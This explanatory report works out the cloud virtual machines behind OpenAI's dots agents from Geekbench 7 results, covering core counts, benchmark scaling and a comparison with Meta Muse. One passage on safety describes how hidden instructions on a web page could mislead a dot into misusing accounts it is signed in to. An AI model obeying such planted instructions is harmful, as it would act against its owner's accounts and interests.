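# The virtual machines behind OpenAI's dots agent: what the Geekbench 7 results show

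## What are dots, and why does each one have its own computer?

Dots are always-on AI agents in ChatGPT. OpenAI launched them on 29 September 2026. An agent here is a language model that uses ordinary software to work through a task over many steps. It opens web pages, runs programs and edits files, and its owner doesn't have to type a new prompt for each step. Each dot has its own cloud computer. This is a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that runs its own operating system on a share of a physical server.

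Reports a day after the launch described results from Geekbench 7, a processor benchmark, that seem to come from these machines. The results suggest that the computer a dot works on has nine cores of an AMD EPYC server processor and nearly 10GB of memory. The language model that directs the work runs elsewhere, on different chips.

### The launch and the product

OpenAI presented dots at DevDay, its annual developer conference in San Francisco. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything", and in the keynote, chief executive Sam Altman compared a dot to "an AI helper that always has your back". According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, their intended jobs include scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements, budgeting, debugging computer systems and writing code.

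Dots run on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's safety report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is dated 3 September, so the model had been public for less than a month when dots launched. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that a dot can reach more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins, which connect to other companies' software. Owners can contact a dot in ChatGPT, by text message, by voice call, or in the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams, according to the Japanese edition of OpenAI's announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). A dot keeps its context across these channels, so a project that begins in ChatGPT can pass to a team in Slack without a new briefing.

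Much of the pitch for dots is about work they do without being asked. When one early tester outside OpenAI forgot to bill a publication, his dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. At OpenAI, dots start investigating as soon as someone reports a bug in the company's Slack. A dot without a task looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. Riley notes that in this mode the dot's connections to its owner's apps are read-only, so it cannot send a message or change a record.

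Subscribers to ChatGPT Pro and Business Premium got dots first. On 2 December, OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and, across plans, to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. The announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, gives more domestic examples than those at DevDay. For instance, a dot might notice that a television its owner bought a few weeks earlier now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the owner approves. Administrators at large organisations had a preview until 18 November, after which dots became available to eligible workspaces unless an administrator opted out. Each member of such a workspace can have one personal dot, according to OpenAI's help page *Getting started with your dot*.

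Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, an early hands-on account by a DevDay attendee, reports that OpenAI plans to eventually allow several dots per user and that, for now, it does not count their work against a subscriber's usage. His impression, which is not a company statement, was that OpenAI set the limit of one dot per user mainly to avoid running out of server capacity. That fits a product in which every new agent comes with a computer.

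Employers can also get "specialist dots", agents that have their own credentials and do a single defined job, such as procurement or invoice processing. OpenAI was still introducing these through small pilots at launch.

A dot's owner can open its cloud computer at any time and see what the dot is doing. Voorhees describes the computer as a "virtual Linux computer" and found that his dot initially had access to nothing else. When a task called for another tool, the dot asked for permission. He could also let it use his Mac, but only one Mac at a time and only while the ChatGPT app was open there.

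According to OpenAI's launch-day safety post, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users choose which apps to connect, define what a dot may do on its own, and can add Custom Rules. Actions that could touch the user's accounts or share information must first pass a check called auto-review. A monitoring system can pause or stop a dot over a safety concern, and the user can also pause it. OpenAI tells users to review consequential work because dots "can still make mistakes".

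The web browser that a dot uses also runs on OpenAI's computers. Since 2 December, the dot can sign in to websites with the owner's saved passwords if the owner approves. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) notes that the approval covers only the sign-in, and that the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the owner clears the cookies. OpenAI says the model does not see the password when the owner uses the password manager 1Password. The company also warns that a web page with hidden instructions could still mislead a dot, although its safeguards make this less likely. A separate machine helps with only part of this problem. A dot misled by a malicious page can't delete files on the owner's laptop unless the owner has connected the laptop, but it can still reach the accounts it has signed in to.

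Meta's personal agent, Muse, is a close rival to dots. It was released in the United States on 8 September 2026, three weeks before DevDay, and also works on a dedicated computer in the cloud. Meta says that most of what people do with Muse is free, and it sells subscriptions to heavier users. Voorhees prefers one feature of Muse: it can join a user's private network through the service Tailscale, which would have saved him from authorising his Macs one by one. In the newest Geekbench runs, the machines that appear to belong to dots score about six times as high as the Muse machine on work shared across all cores.

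### How the model and the computer divide the work

A language model takes in text and images and produces text. It runs on accelerators, which are chips, such as graphics processors, that specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks. That arithmetic cannot open a file or load a web page. When a model "uses a tool", it writes a request in an agreed format for another program to carry out, and that program needs a computer to run on.

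*From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes in detail the computer environment that OpenAI built for its Responses API, which outside developers use to connect their software to OpenAI's models. The Responses API is a different product from dots, and its environment is a container rather than a virtual machine. A container is an isolated compartment that normally shares the core of an operating system with other containers, whereas a virtual machine runs a whole operating system of its own. The loop between model and computer that the paper describes is still the clearest public example of how an agent of this kind works.

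Suppose a user asks which products had declining sales this quarter and wants the answer as a spreadsheet. The commands below are illustrative, but the mechanism is the one Xu and colleagues describe.

1. The Responses API gathers the request, the earlier conversation and the instructions for the available tools into one input for the model.
2. The model processes that input on accelerators in a data centre and returns a shell command, a line of text of the sort that a programmer types into a terminal. This first command might download the sales figures and save them in a database file.
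3. The API service forwards the command to the container. An ordinary processor runs it there, fetches the figures and writes the file to disk.
4. The output of the command streams back and becomes part of the model's next input. A long printout could crowd out everything else, so the model sets a cap for each command, for example 1,000 characters. The API then keeps the beginning and the end of the output and marks the gap.
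5. The model returns a second command: a query that picks out the products whose sales fell. Only those rows come back, which is cheaper and faster than placing the whole table in the model's input.
6. A third command runs a short program that writes the spreadsheet. The model receives confirmation, returns a final answer with no further command in it, and the loop stops.

The model and the container take turns, so the user waits for the total time that both take. But the model can return several commands in one step, and the API can run them at the same time in separate container sessions, so that one searches files while another fetches data.

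The container also lets the model store information outside its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. A long task fills this window, so OpenAI uses compaction, in which the model condenses the earlier conversation into a much shorter record, then continues from that record and the most valuable parts of the old window. Files in the container stay on disk without being condensed, and the model can return a command to read one when the task requires it.

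All outgoing requests from the container pass through a proxy, which checks them against a list of permitted destinations. Passwords and access keys never enter the container. The model and the container use placeholders instead, which are replaced with the real values only when a request leaves for an approved address.

赛博禅心 (2026), in *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, a Chinese-language account of DevDay, reports that dots run on the Codex harness, which OpenAI released as open source at the conference. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and a harness is the program that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results. A dot therefore probably goes through the same cycle as the Responses API, with a virtual machine in place of the container, though the output caps and network rules may well differ.

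Agents had computers before September 2026. OpenAI gave one to ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Its tools included a remote visual browser and a terminal with limited network access, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* quotes the company's description of a typical sequence: the model opens a page in the browser, downloads a file, changes it with a terminal command, and views the result in the browser. These steps have to happen on the same machine so that each one has access to the file.

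Dots have that requirement for days or weeks. A dot that monitors apartment listings, or updates a presentation as new figures come in, needs somewhere to keep unfinished files between work sessions. The owner's laptop is a poor place for them because the owner may close it. If all dots shared one large computer, only the operating system's internal controls would separate different people's documents and signed-in browsers. Giving each dot its own virtual machine avoids both problems, and these are probably the main reasons for the design.

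### Hosts, virtual machines and cores

A cloud operator can serve many users from one large server by dividing it into virtual machines. The physical server is called the host, and software called a hypervisor splits its processor time and memory among the virtual machines.

A core is a processing unit that can run a program by itself. On many server processors, each core can handle two streams of instructions, called threads, at once. The two threads share the core's arithmetic circuits, so the second mostly uses them when the first leaves them idle. Two threads on one core therefore get more done than one thread, but usually much less than two separate cores would. A small host with four of these cores can run eight threads at once.

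Now the operator creates a virtual machine with four virtual CPUs, or vCPUs, which are the processors that appear inside the virtual machine. The operator can let each vCPU stand for one thread, so that the machine occupies two of the host's cores and leaves room for another machine of the same size. The operator can instead let each vCPU stand for a whole core, which fills the host. The operating system inside can show four processors either way, although the machine has twice as many physical cores in the second case. The processor count shown inside a virtual machine is therefore an uncertain guide to its physical hardware, and speed measurements help to show how much it has.

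A processor benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as compressing files or processing images, that a tester runs on different computers under the same rules. A computer that finishes the tasks sooner gets a higher score.

A virtual machine's Geekbench score doesn't measure the ability of GPT-6 Astra. A faster machine returns the same output to the model, only sooner. If the model takes 30 seconds to produce a command and the machine takes 6 seconds to run it, a machine six times as fast shortens the step from 36 seconds to 31. A larger machine can also let a job finish that may otherwise run out of memory or hit a time limit on a slow processor. But if OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with a much weaker model and kept the same virtual machines, their Geekbench scores would not change, because the benchmark doesn't use the accelerators that run the model.

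## What did the Geekbench results record, and how sure is the link to dots?

The most widely repeated Geekbench 7 result for dots is a multi-core score of 9,435, posted on X. Downing (2026) covered it for Tom's Hardware in *Geekbench 7 results suggest OpenAI’s dots agent runs on nine-core AMD EPYC* on 30 September, the day after the launch. Downing treats the link to dots as an inference and says someone uploaded the score to Geekbench's public database four days before the launch, which would be 25 September, when no subscriber had a dot yet.

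### The reported machine

Other sites gave a fuller description of the machine. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az OpenAI dot ágense AMD EPYC processzorokon fut* (2026), a short Hungarian news item, appeared about 45 minutes after Downing's article. It cites no source and states as fact that dots run on this hardware.

*OpenAI发布Dot智能体* (2026), from the Chinese site DoNews, also lists the processor, memory and storage as though OpenAI had announced them at DevDay. DoNews labels the item as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI announced. Its time stamp is 23:14 on 30 September. If that is Beijing time, the item came out almost three hours before Downing's article and can't have drawn on it.

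The single-core score comes from MPAK (2026), *Для каждого ИИ-агента OpenAI dots выделена виртуальная машина с девятью ядрами CPU*, a 3 October article on the Russian site iXBT.com. MPAK credits another hardware site, Wccftech. The article says the Geekbench data "apparently" reveal what the machines are, but its headline omits that word.

The last column of the table shows whether the result pages of earlier Geekbench versions include each property.

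| Property | Reported value | Who gives it | On a Geekbench result page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | AMD EPYC 9V74 | MPAK, HardverFokusz.hu, DoNews | Yes |
| Cores in the virtual machine | 9 | Downing, MPAK, HardverFokusz.hu, DoNews | Yes |
| Memory | 9.73GB | HardverFokusz.hu, DoNews; rounded by Downing and MPAK | Yes |
| Storage | 32GB | MPAK, HardverFokusz.hu, DoNews | No |
| Operating system | Ubuntu 24.04.3 or Debian | HardverFokusz.hu, DoNews | Yes, but only one |
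| Single-core score | 1,667 | MPAK | Yes |
| Multi-core score | 9,435 | Downing, MPAK, HardverFokusz.hu | Yes |

The reports agree wherever they overlap, but this does little to confirm the figures. Two sites both give 9.73GB and both write "Ubuntu 24.04.3 or Debian", so they probably took their figures from the same source, perhaps Wccftech's article or posts on X.

The storage figure is more informative because it probably didn't come from Geekbench. DoNews also says the machine has Blender for 3D graphics, Kdenlive for video editing and Godot for making games, and HardverFokusz.hu mentions the Chromium browser. A benchmark record wouldn't list these programs, so either OpenAI described part of the machine or someone with access to a dot looked at what was on its computer.

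A Geekbench record names only one operating system, so the choice of two also suggests more than one observation. OpenAI may have prepared two versions of the machine, or it may run a Debian container inside an Ubuntu virtual machine. A benchmark that runs in such a container records Debian, because it reads the system's name from the container's files. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) describes a similar setup in Muse, where each user's virtual machine contains several environments with different roles.

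The 9.73GB memory figure is consistent with an allotment of 10GB. Linux reserves some memory when it starts, which leaves programs slightly less than the host provides. A small virtual machine in Geekbench's database, for example, is listed with 1.93GB, presumably out of 2GB.

### How a virtual machine gets into the database

*Geekbench 7 introduces biggest overhaul yet* (Khullar, 2026) reported the benchmark's introduction on 23 July, so the database held only about nine weeks of version 7 results when the 9,435 score arrived.

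Anyone who can run a program on a dot's computer can in principle benchmark it. The owner can ask the dot to download and start Geekbench, or take over the computer and run it by hand. In *实测ChatGPT dot后，我明白了大厂为什么必须做个人智能*, a hands-on test from October, 象先志 (2026) describes taking control this way and complains that the computer lagged. Muse offers a similar route. Roach (2026) reported in *Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts with two cores* that the agent can pass terminal commands to its Ubuntu system. That article appeared on 25 September, the same day the 9,435 result was uploaded. This may be a coincidence, or the article may have given someone with early access to a dot a reason to run a comparison.

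Geekbench collects a description of the computer, runs its tests, calculates the single-core and multi-core scores, and uploads everything to a public web page. In earlier versions, the free edition uploaded every result automatically. If version 7 works the same way, an OpenAI employee or an outside tester could have published a result from an unreleased product without meaning to.

The description comes from inside the virtual machine, where the host controls much of the information programs can get. For example, a program gets the processor's name by executing the CPUID instruction. On a physical computer, this returns the name stored in the chip. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor can intercept the instruction and return a different name. The hypervisor also supplies the computer's model name, number of processors and amount of memory.

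Older records show how much the description can differ from the hardware. One that Geekbench (2026) published in March lists the processor as "AMD EPYC Processor (with IBPB)", a generic name that fits many chips, and the computer as a standard PC with an Intel chipset, which couldn't physically hold an AMD processor. Both names come from QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware.

The reported clock speed is also evidently a poor guide to how fast the processor ran. A list of results from Geekbench (2025) includes four virtual machines with two cores each and the same generic EPYC name. The highest reported speed among them, 4,200MHz, is 87% above the lowest, 2,250MHz, but the single-core score of the machine with the highest speed is only 7% above that of the machine with the lowest.

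The core count in a dots record needs the most careful reading. In one Geekbench (2025) record, a virtual machine appears to have eight EPYC processors with 60 cores in total, although EPYC servers hold at most two processors. Another Geekbench (2025) record shows a single EPYC 9274F with 48 cores, but the real 9274F has 24 cores and can run 48 threads. Either the host presented each thread as a core, or it combined two processors into one. "Nine cores" in a dots record therefore means nine vCPUs, which may be whole cores or threads.

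The processor's name is probably more reliable. Hosts that hide their hardware usually show a generic label, whereas "EPYC 9V74" is a specific, obscure part number. A host could show that name in place of the real one, but it has no obvious reason to. The scores are harder for a host to inflate, because it can slow a virtual machine down by limiting its processor time but can't make it faster than the chip underneath. A person running the benchmark with full control of the operating system could falsify the description or tamper with the test, but the reported figures show no sign of this.

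### The run of 25 September and the newest runs

Downing's "about six times" compares Muse with the newest runs, but the 9,435 score comes from an older run, on 25 September. Dividing 9,435 by six gives a Muse score of roughly 1,570, which is valid only if the newest runs scored about the same as the older one.

Later coverage makes this mistake more likely. HardverFokusz.hu and MPAK both give 9,435 as the score of a dots machine, without the upload date or any newer score. MPAK did so three days after Downing had separated the older run from the newest ones. A reader of either article would take a result from before the launch for the performance of the finished product, and wouldn't learn how much the runs vary.

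Some variation in scores is normal even if OpenAI changed nothing. HardverFokusz.hu gives the 9V74 a base speed of 2.6GHz and a boost speed of 3.7GHz, which is 42% higher. A processor with little other work can stay near its boost speed, but one running many busy virtual machines is usually slower, so the same virtual machine could score quite differently at different times. Other virtual machines on the host may also compete for memory and for time on the same cores.

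Runs can also agree closely. In Geekbench's list from 2025, two virtual machines with the same processor name and reported speed differ by less than 1% in both scores. If several dots runs were that close to each other, a clear gap between them and the 25 September run would suggest a change in the machine or its host, but the same gap could be chance if the runs varied widely.

Downing's headline leaves unclear whether the newest runs came after the launch or were only more recent than 25 September. Runs after the launch could have come from paying subscribers with working dots, but earlier runs would have the same weakness as the 9,435 result.

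### Is the EPYC 9V74 a Microsoft processor?

The 9V74 has 80 cores of AMD's Zen 4 design, which dates from 2022. MPAK says the processors are not the newest. AMD's public catalogue of Zen 4 server chips doesn't include the 9V74, which suggests that AMD makes it for a particular customer.

That customer is probably Microsoft. AMD has put a V in the same position in the names of other processors made for Microsoft's Azure cloud, such as the 7V73X and the 9V33X, which Azure uses in its virtual machines for scientific computing. If the name in the record is genuine, the machine was most likely in an Azure data centre. MPAK writes that dots run on OpenAI's own servers. This may only mean servers that OpenAI controls, but if it means servers that OpenAI owns, the processor's name is evidence against the claim.

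The rest of the name is less useful because EPYC processors are common in every large cloud. OpenAI also uses them outside dots. *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI pairs its own accelerator chip, Jalapeño, with EPYC processors of the newer Turin generation. The 9V74 is an older model, so the dots results don't seem to come from those servers.

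An Azure processor doesn't identify the customer either. Anyone with a credit card can rent an Azure virtual machine and run Geekbench on it. If the record contained only the processor's name, a very large number of customers could have produced it.

The machine's size suggests that an Azure customer used its own software to divide a larger rented machine into smaller ones. Azure's ordinary virtual machines have an even number of vCPUs, such as 2, 4, 8 or 16, and typically at least 2GB of memory for each one. The machine in the record has nine vCPUs and only about 1.1GB for each. OpenAI has good reason to divide servers this way, since it needs a separate computer for every dot. Other companies that rent out small computers for AI agents also have good reason to do this, so the size alone doesn't show that the machine is OpenAI's.

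Ordinary Azure machines usually list "Microsoft Corporation Virtual Machine" as the computer's model. A different model name in the Geekbench record, or none, would support the idea that a customer had added its own layer of virtual machines on top. MPAK, HardverFokusz.hu and DoNews do not report the model.

Even a firm link to Azure would apply only to the benchmarked machines. OpenAI also buys computing capacity from other cloud companies, including Oracle and Amazon. A dot that starts in another region, or when Azure is full, might run on a different processor.

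### Did the results come from a dot?

MPAK and HardverFokusz.hu don't name the uploader or the person who posted the score on X. A Geekbench result page doesn't show which product a virtual machine belongs to, so someone had to link the 9,435 result to dots by other means. How reliable that link is depends on how they made it.

If a tester opened a dot's computer, saw an EPYC 9V74 with nine cores and 9.73GB of memory, and then found the same specifications in the database, the match would be good evidence, because few unrelated machines would share them. But if people first found a nine-core machine in the database, guessed that it was a dot because the date was close to the launch, and copied its specifications into articles about dots, the agreement between the record and the articles would be circular.

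The details that Geekbench doesn't normally record support the first account. Someone learned that the machine had 32GB of storage and a particular set of programs, and the obvious way to learn that is to look inside a dot. The Linux system also matches Voorhees's hands-on description. But the list of most of the programs comes from a machine-generated DoNews item, which could have combined facts about dots with facts about an unrelated benchmark.

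The early date doesn't rule out a dots machine, because OpenAI's staff and early testers already had dots and could have benchmarked one on 25 September. But a run that early could have come from a test version with a different amount of processor time, or from a different type of host, which might affect the 9,435 result. Downing's headline describes the dots machines in general as having nine cores and nearly 10GB. If that includes the newest runs, OpenAI probably kept the machines the same size.

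The result could also belong to another OpenAI product, since ChatGPT agent has its own computer and Codex can work in the cloud. OpenAI may well use the same virtual machines for several of these products, in which case a benchmark from any of them would produce much the same record. If the result came from another product, the attribution to dots would be wrong, but the description of dots' hardware could still be right.

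None of the three articles that fill in the specifications cites OpenAI for them. HardverFokusz.hu and DoNews give no source, and MPAK relies on Wccftech. Downing's use of "suggest" also fits a journalist without confirmation. The link to dots is still more likely than not, mainly because the machine has such an odd size and someone seems to have looked inside it. The evidence that dots use this type of machine is better than the evidence that the 9,435 run came from a dot.

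The evidence is even weaker for the claim, in MPAK's headline and in DoNews, that every dot has this machine. XenoSpectrum makes the same point about Muse, saying that Meta doesn't guarantee everyone the two vCPUs and roughly 8GB that users observed. It says Meta should clarify whether the machines differ between price plans. It also notes that a Muse user's files persist even though the same virtual machine doesn't run all the time. If dots work like this, a dot could run on different hardware from one day to the next.

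These results also appeared before dots reached Plus subscribers, who pay only $20 a month according to 新浪科技's *刚刚，ChatGPT dots 全面开放！自带云电脑，Plus 免费领养（附教程）* (2026). OpenAI could give them the same nine-core machine, the same machine with less guaranteed processor time, or a smaller one.

Any dot user can run the Linux command `lscpu` to see the processor's name and the number of vCPUs, and `free` to see the memory. If a user posted a Geekbench result with a recording of the dot's screen during the run, that would directly link the machine to a dot. Several such results from different plans and regions would show whether nine cores and 10GB of memory are standard.

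## Why did dots score about six times as high as Meta Muse?

Most of the gap comes from the number of virtual CPUs (vCPUs), since the dots machine has nine and the Muse machine has two. But that is only 4.5 times as many, and the newest dots runs scored about six times as high even though Meta's hosts have the newer processor. The rest is probably because Muse's two vCPUs share one physical core or have limited processor time.

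### How Geekbench 7 produces its scores

The tasks in Geekbench 7 resemble everyday software. *Geekbench 7* (Poole, 2026), the release notice from the founder of Primate Labs, announces new media tasks and "a smarter multi-core benchmark". *Geekbench 7 Analysis and Early Results* (2026), by the hardware testing company Signal65, describes the tasks. One encodes a screen-sharing video, and another decodes video while a speech-recognition model writes live captions. Others compress files, edit photographs, display PDF documents, simulate the physics of a game and load web pages.

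Geekbench 7 scores are scaled so that a desktop computer with an AMD Ryzen 7 7700 gets 2,500 points. The earlier baseline was an Intel Core i7-12700, according to TweakTown. Because the baseline changed and the tasks now use larger files, version 7 scores are not comparable with version 6 scores. If double the score still means double the speed, as in earlier versions, the dots machine's single-core score of 1,667 means that one of its vCPUs is about two thirds as fast as a Ryzen 7 7700 core.

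The 2,500 points must refer to one core of the reference desktop. Signal65 measured a multi-core score of 22,871 on a laptop with a Qualcomm Snapdragon processor. If 2,500 were the score for all eight cores of the desktop's Ryzen processor, the laptop would be about nine times as fast as the desktop, which isn't plausible. Single-core and multi-core scores therefore seem to use the same scale, so dividing the multi-core score by the single-core score shows roughly how much the additional cores contribute.

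Geekbench combines the scores for individual tasks into an overall score, so a sixfold gap in overall scores doesn't mean that every task ran six times as fast. Poole's notice doesn't give the formula, and the choice of formula can make a large difference. If a computer runs one task nine times as fast as the reference and another at the same speed, the ordinary average of nine and one is five, but the geometric mean, the square root of nine times one, is three.

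Under a new rule, the multi-core test runs a task on several threads only if real applications do the same work that way, according to Poole's explanation quoted in *Geekbench 7 has been released*. The test leaves out the HTML5 Browser task, for example, because browsers do most of their work on one thread. MacRumors' *Geekbench 7 Launches With Redesigned Multi-Core and GPU Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same rule.

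In Geekbench 6, the cores work together on one job instead of each running a separate copy. Poole doesn't say in his explanation how threads divide a job in version 7, but a test that imitates real applications probably works in much the same way. Sharing a job is harder than running copies of it because the cores have to exchange data and wait for each other.

The new rule favours computers with many cores. Signal65 ran Geekbench 6 and Geekbench 7 on four laptops and averaged three runs of each. On the Snapdragon laptop, which had the most cores, the single-core score was about 15% lower in Geekbench 7 and the multi-core score was almost 16% higher. The ratio of multi-core to single-core score therefore grew by about 36%, compared with about 14% on the AMD laptop. Signal65 tested only one laptop per processor, but the direction of the change makes sense because removing tasks that gain little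 from more cores makes the number of cores matter more. The gap between dots and Muse would probably be smaller in Geekbench 6.

### How much do nine cores add?

The two reported scores for the dots machine give its scaling factor:

9,435 / 1,667 ≈ 5.7

With perfect scaling, nine cores would do nine times the work of one. The machine's multi-core score was 5.7 times its single-core score, or about 63% of perfect scaling. The figure is approximate because the single-core score includes the browser task and the multi-core score doesn't.

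A loss of this size is normal. In a Geekbench 6 list from Geekbench (2025), an EPYC machine with four cores scored 1,888 on one core and 5,832 on all of them, which is 77% of perfect scaling. In another list from Geekbench (2025), a desktop computer with a 12-core Ryzen 9 5900X scored 2,122 and 9,913, or 39%. The desktop would probably do better under version 7's rule, but it wasn't shared with other customers' virtual machines, so much of the loss can occur without a shared host.

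One cause is work that only one core can do. A program that compresses a folder may have to list the files before it can divide them among the cores, then join the results at the end. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, gives the speedup from *n* cores when a share *p* of the work can run in parallel:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *n*)

For nine cores and a speedup of 5.7, *p* is about 0.93. If a job takes one core 100 seconds and 7.4 seconds of that can't be divided, nine cores take 7.4 seconds for that part and 10.3 seconds for the rest. The total is 17.7 seconds, or 5.7 times as fast. Work that can't be divided could therefore explain the whole loss if it made up about 7% of the job. The real share is probably smaller on average, since other things also slow the machine down, and it varies between tasks. On the Snapdragon laptop, for example, Signal65 recorded 38,704 in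 the Ray Tracer task, 69% above the laptop's overall multi-core score.

Memory is another likely cause. A core working alone shares the processor's cache and connection to main memory only with other virtual machines, but nine cores working at once also compete with each other for both. If cores have to wait for data, adding more may do little to speed up tasks that process large images or files.

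Two vCPUs may also share a physical core, but this probably isn't the main cause here. Geekbench lists two virtual machines with two vCPUs each whose multi-core scores were only 1.19 and 1.27 times their single-core scores, roughly what two threads on one core would produce. If the dots machine ran nine threads on five cores, with four pairs and one thread alone, gains of that size would limit its scaling factor to about 5.8 to 6.1. The observed 5.7 would then mean that indivisible work and competition for memory reduced the scaling very little. The nine vCPUs therefore probably ran on more than five physical cores during the test, although the gain from a second thread could be larger in version 7.

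Other busy virtual machines on the same host can lower the multi-core score more than the single-core score. If the hypervisor pauses one of nine vCPUs to run another virtual machine, the other eight may finish their parts of the job and then have to wait. In the single-core test, the hypervisor can move the one busy thread to whichever core is free.

Clock speed probably matters less. A drop from the 9V74's boost speed to its base speed would explain most of the loss, but nine busy cores are only about a ninth of an 80-core processor and are unlikely to cause such a drop by themselves. The load from other virtual machines affects the clock speed in both tests.

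The single-core score is also consistent with a dots vCPU that can use most of a core when the others are idle. In a Geekbench record, another virtual machine with a 9V74, on Microsoft's platform, scored 2,017 on the version 6 single-core test. The AMD and Intel laptops that Signal65 tested scored 9% to 10% lower on version 7 than on version 6, and a similar drop would bring 2,017 down to about 1,830. The dots score of 1,667 is roughly 9% below that. The comparison is loose because the machines and operating conditions differ.

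### The Muse machine

Roach reported on 25 September that the Muse machine has two cores and 8GB of memory. It runs on an AMD EPYC 9D25, a server processor from the newer Turin generation with 128 cores and 256 threads.

According to XenoSpectrum, Rohan Adwankar found that his Muse machine had two vCPUs, 7.7GiB of memory and about 100GB of persistent storage, and another tester found the same vCPU count and memory on theirs. XenoSpectrum notes that two vCPUs don't necessarily mean two physical cores reserved for one user. Meta has not said how the machines perform at busy times.

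Neither XenoSpectrum nor HardverFokusz.hu gives a Geekbench score for the Muse machine, though HardverFokusz.hu contrasts Muse's two vCPUs with dots. Downing's ratio gives a rough multi-core estimate of 1,570 for Muse, slightly less than the dots machine's single-core score, so Muse's two vCPUs together would be a little slower than one dots vCPU.

Muse's newer processor, the EPYC 9D25, does not seem to be faster per core than the 9V74 that dots uses. Figures from PassMark, another processor benchmark, allow an indirect comparison through a third chip, the EPYC 9745. *AMD EPYC 9D25 vs EPYC 9745* gives single-thread ratings of 2,481 for the 9D25 and 2,806 for the 9745. *AMD EPYC 9745 vs EPYC 9V74* puts the 9745 about 9% ahead of the 9V74, which implies a rating of roughly 2,570 for the 9V74, about 4% higher than the 9D25's. PassMark had only two samples of the 9D25, so the safest reading is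 that the two processors are about equal per thread.

The size of the cache suggests why. PassMark lists 256MB of level 3 cache, the large cache that cores share, for the 128-core 9D25, or 2MB per core. The Geekbench record of a 9V74 lists 320MB for 80 cores, or 4MB per core. AMD's Turin generation includes a version with smaller, slower cores, so that more fit into a processor. The 9745 is one of these chips, and the 9D25 is probably another, because it has the same number of cores and the same amount of level 3 cache. Such a processor can run many small virtual machines efficiently without making any one especially fast.

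### Breaking down the sixfold gap

The simplest breakdown separates the number of vCPUs from the score per vCPU:

6 ≈ 4.5 × 1.3

The dots machine has nine vCPUs and Meta Muse's has two, which gives a factor of 4.5. The dots machine also scores about 1.3 times as much per vCPU, roughly 1,050 points against 790.

This breakdown understates how badly the Muse machine does, because a machine with two vCPUs should lose less efficiency when splitting up work than one with nine. If the same 7.4% of the work is indivisible, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1.86 for two vCPUs, or 93% of perfect scaling. Nine vCPUs, with a speedup of 5.7, should therefore be about three times as fast as two, rather than the 4.5 times expected from perfect scaling. That leaves a factor of about two in the sixfold gap to explain.

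The difference in processors explains very little of this gap. Adjusting the dots single-core score for the 4% difference in PassMark's ratings gives an expected Muse single-core score of about 1,610. Muse's implied multi-core score is 1,570. If both estimates are right, the second Muse vCPU added no performance.

The table estimates the score each arrangement would produce, starting from the estimated single-core score of 1,610, and compares it with the dots score of 9,435. The gains in the second and third rows come from Geekbench 6 results for virtual machines with two vCPUs. The second vCPU multiplied the score by 1.70 to 1.77 in the Geekbench list that includes the four-core machine, but by only 1.19 and 1.27 in the results mentioned earlier. The records do not show which machines had whole cores, so the table's labels are an interpretation.

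| How Muse's two vCPUs might run | Multi-core score divided by single-core score | Expected Muse multi-core score | Expected dots advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two whole cores, with no loss | 2.00 | 3,210 | 2.9 times |
| Two whole cores, with ordinary losses | 1.70–1.77 | 2,730–2,850 | 3.3–3.5 times |
| Two threads of one core | 1.19–1.27 | 1,910–2,050 | 4.6–4.9 times |
| Two vCPUs with a combined limit of one core's time | 1.00 | 1,610 | 5.9 times |

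If the Muse machine had two whole cores running at full speed, dots would score well under six times as high, even with ordinary losses. The Muse machine therefore probably has less than two cores' worth of processing power. In cloud computing, a vCPU is often a single thread, and XenoSpectrum's warning about physical cores is consistent with that. If Muse's two vCPUs are threads of the same core, that would explain much of the gap. Indirect evidence supports this explanation, but a factor of 1.2 to 1.3 would remain unexplained.

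A cap on processor time fits the numbers best, but this is conjecture. Linux and hypervisors can both enforce one. For example, a host could allow a virtual machine 100 milliseconds of processor time in every 100-millisecond period, counted across both vCPUs. One busy thread could then run without interruption, but two would use up the allowance in 50 milliseconds and wait for the next period. The single-core score would be normal, and the multi-core score would be about the same as the single-core score. The command `nproc`, which Adwankar used to count the vCPUs, would still show two.

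XenoSpectrum reports that the Muse agent's code runs in a container inside the virtual machine, so Meta could apply such a cap to the container, the whole machine or both. A user who can read the container's `cpu.max` setting could check whether the container is capped. A cap on the whole machine is harder to see from inside, although it may appear as "steal time", the share of time in which a vCPU is ready to run but the host doesn't let it.

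Other busy virtual machines on the same host could have a similar effect. If each Muse vCPU ran on a different core while another virtual machine used that core's second thread, both vCPUs would be slow even in the single-core test. Based on the same Geekbench 6 gains, each would run at about 60% to 64% of its normal speed, and the dots advantage would be 5.2 to 5.8 times. Cloud operators often avoid this arrangement because data can sometimes leak between programs that share a core. Meta may avoid it too, and there is no direct evidence that its hosts were busy during the runs.

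Clock speed is also an open question, because HardverFokusz.hu gives speeds for the 9V74 but PassMark lists none for the 9D25. PassMark's ratings already reflect the speeds its two samples reached. For clock speed to explain a factor of two, Meta's hosts would have to run far more slowly than the computers in those samples.

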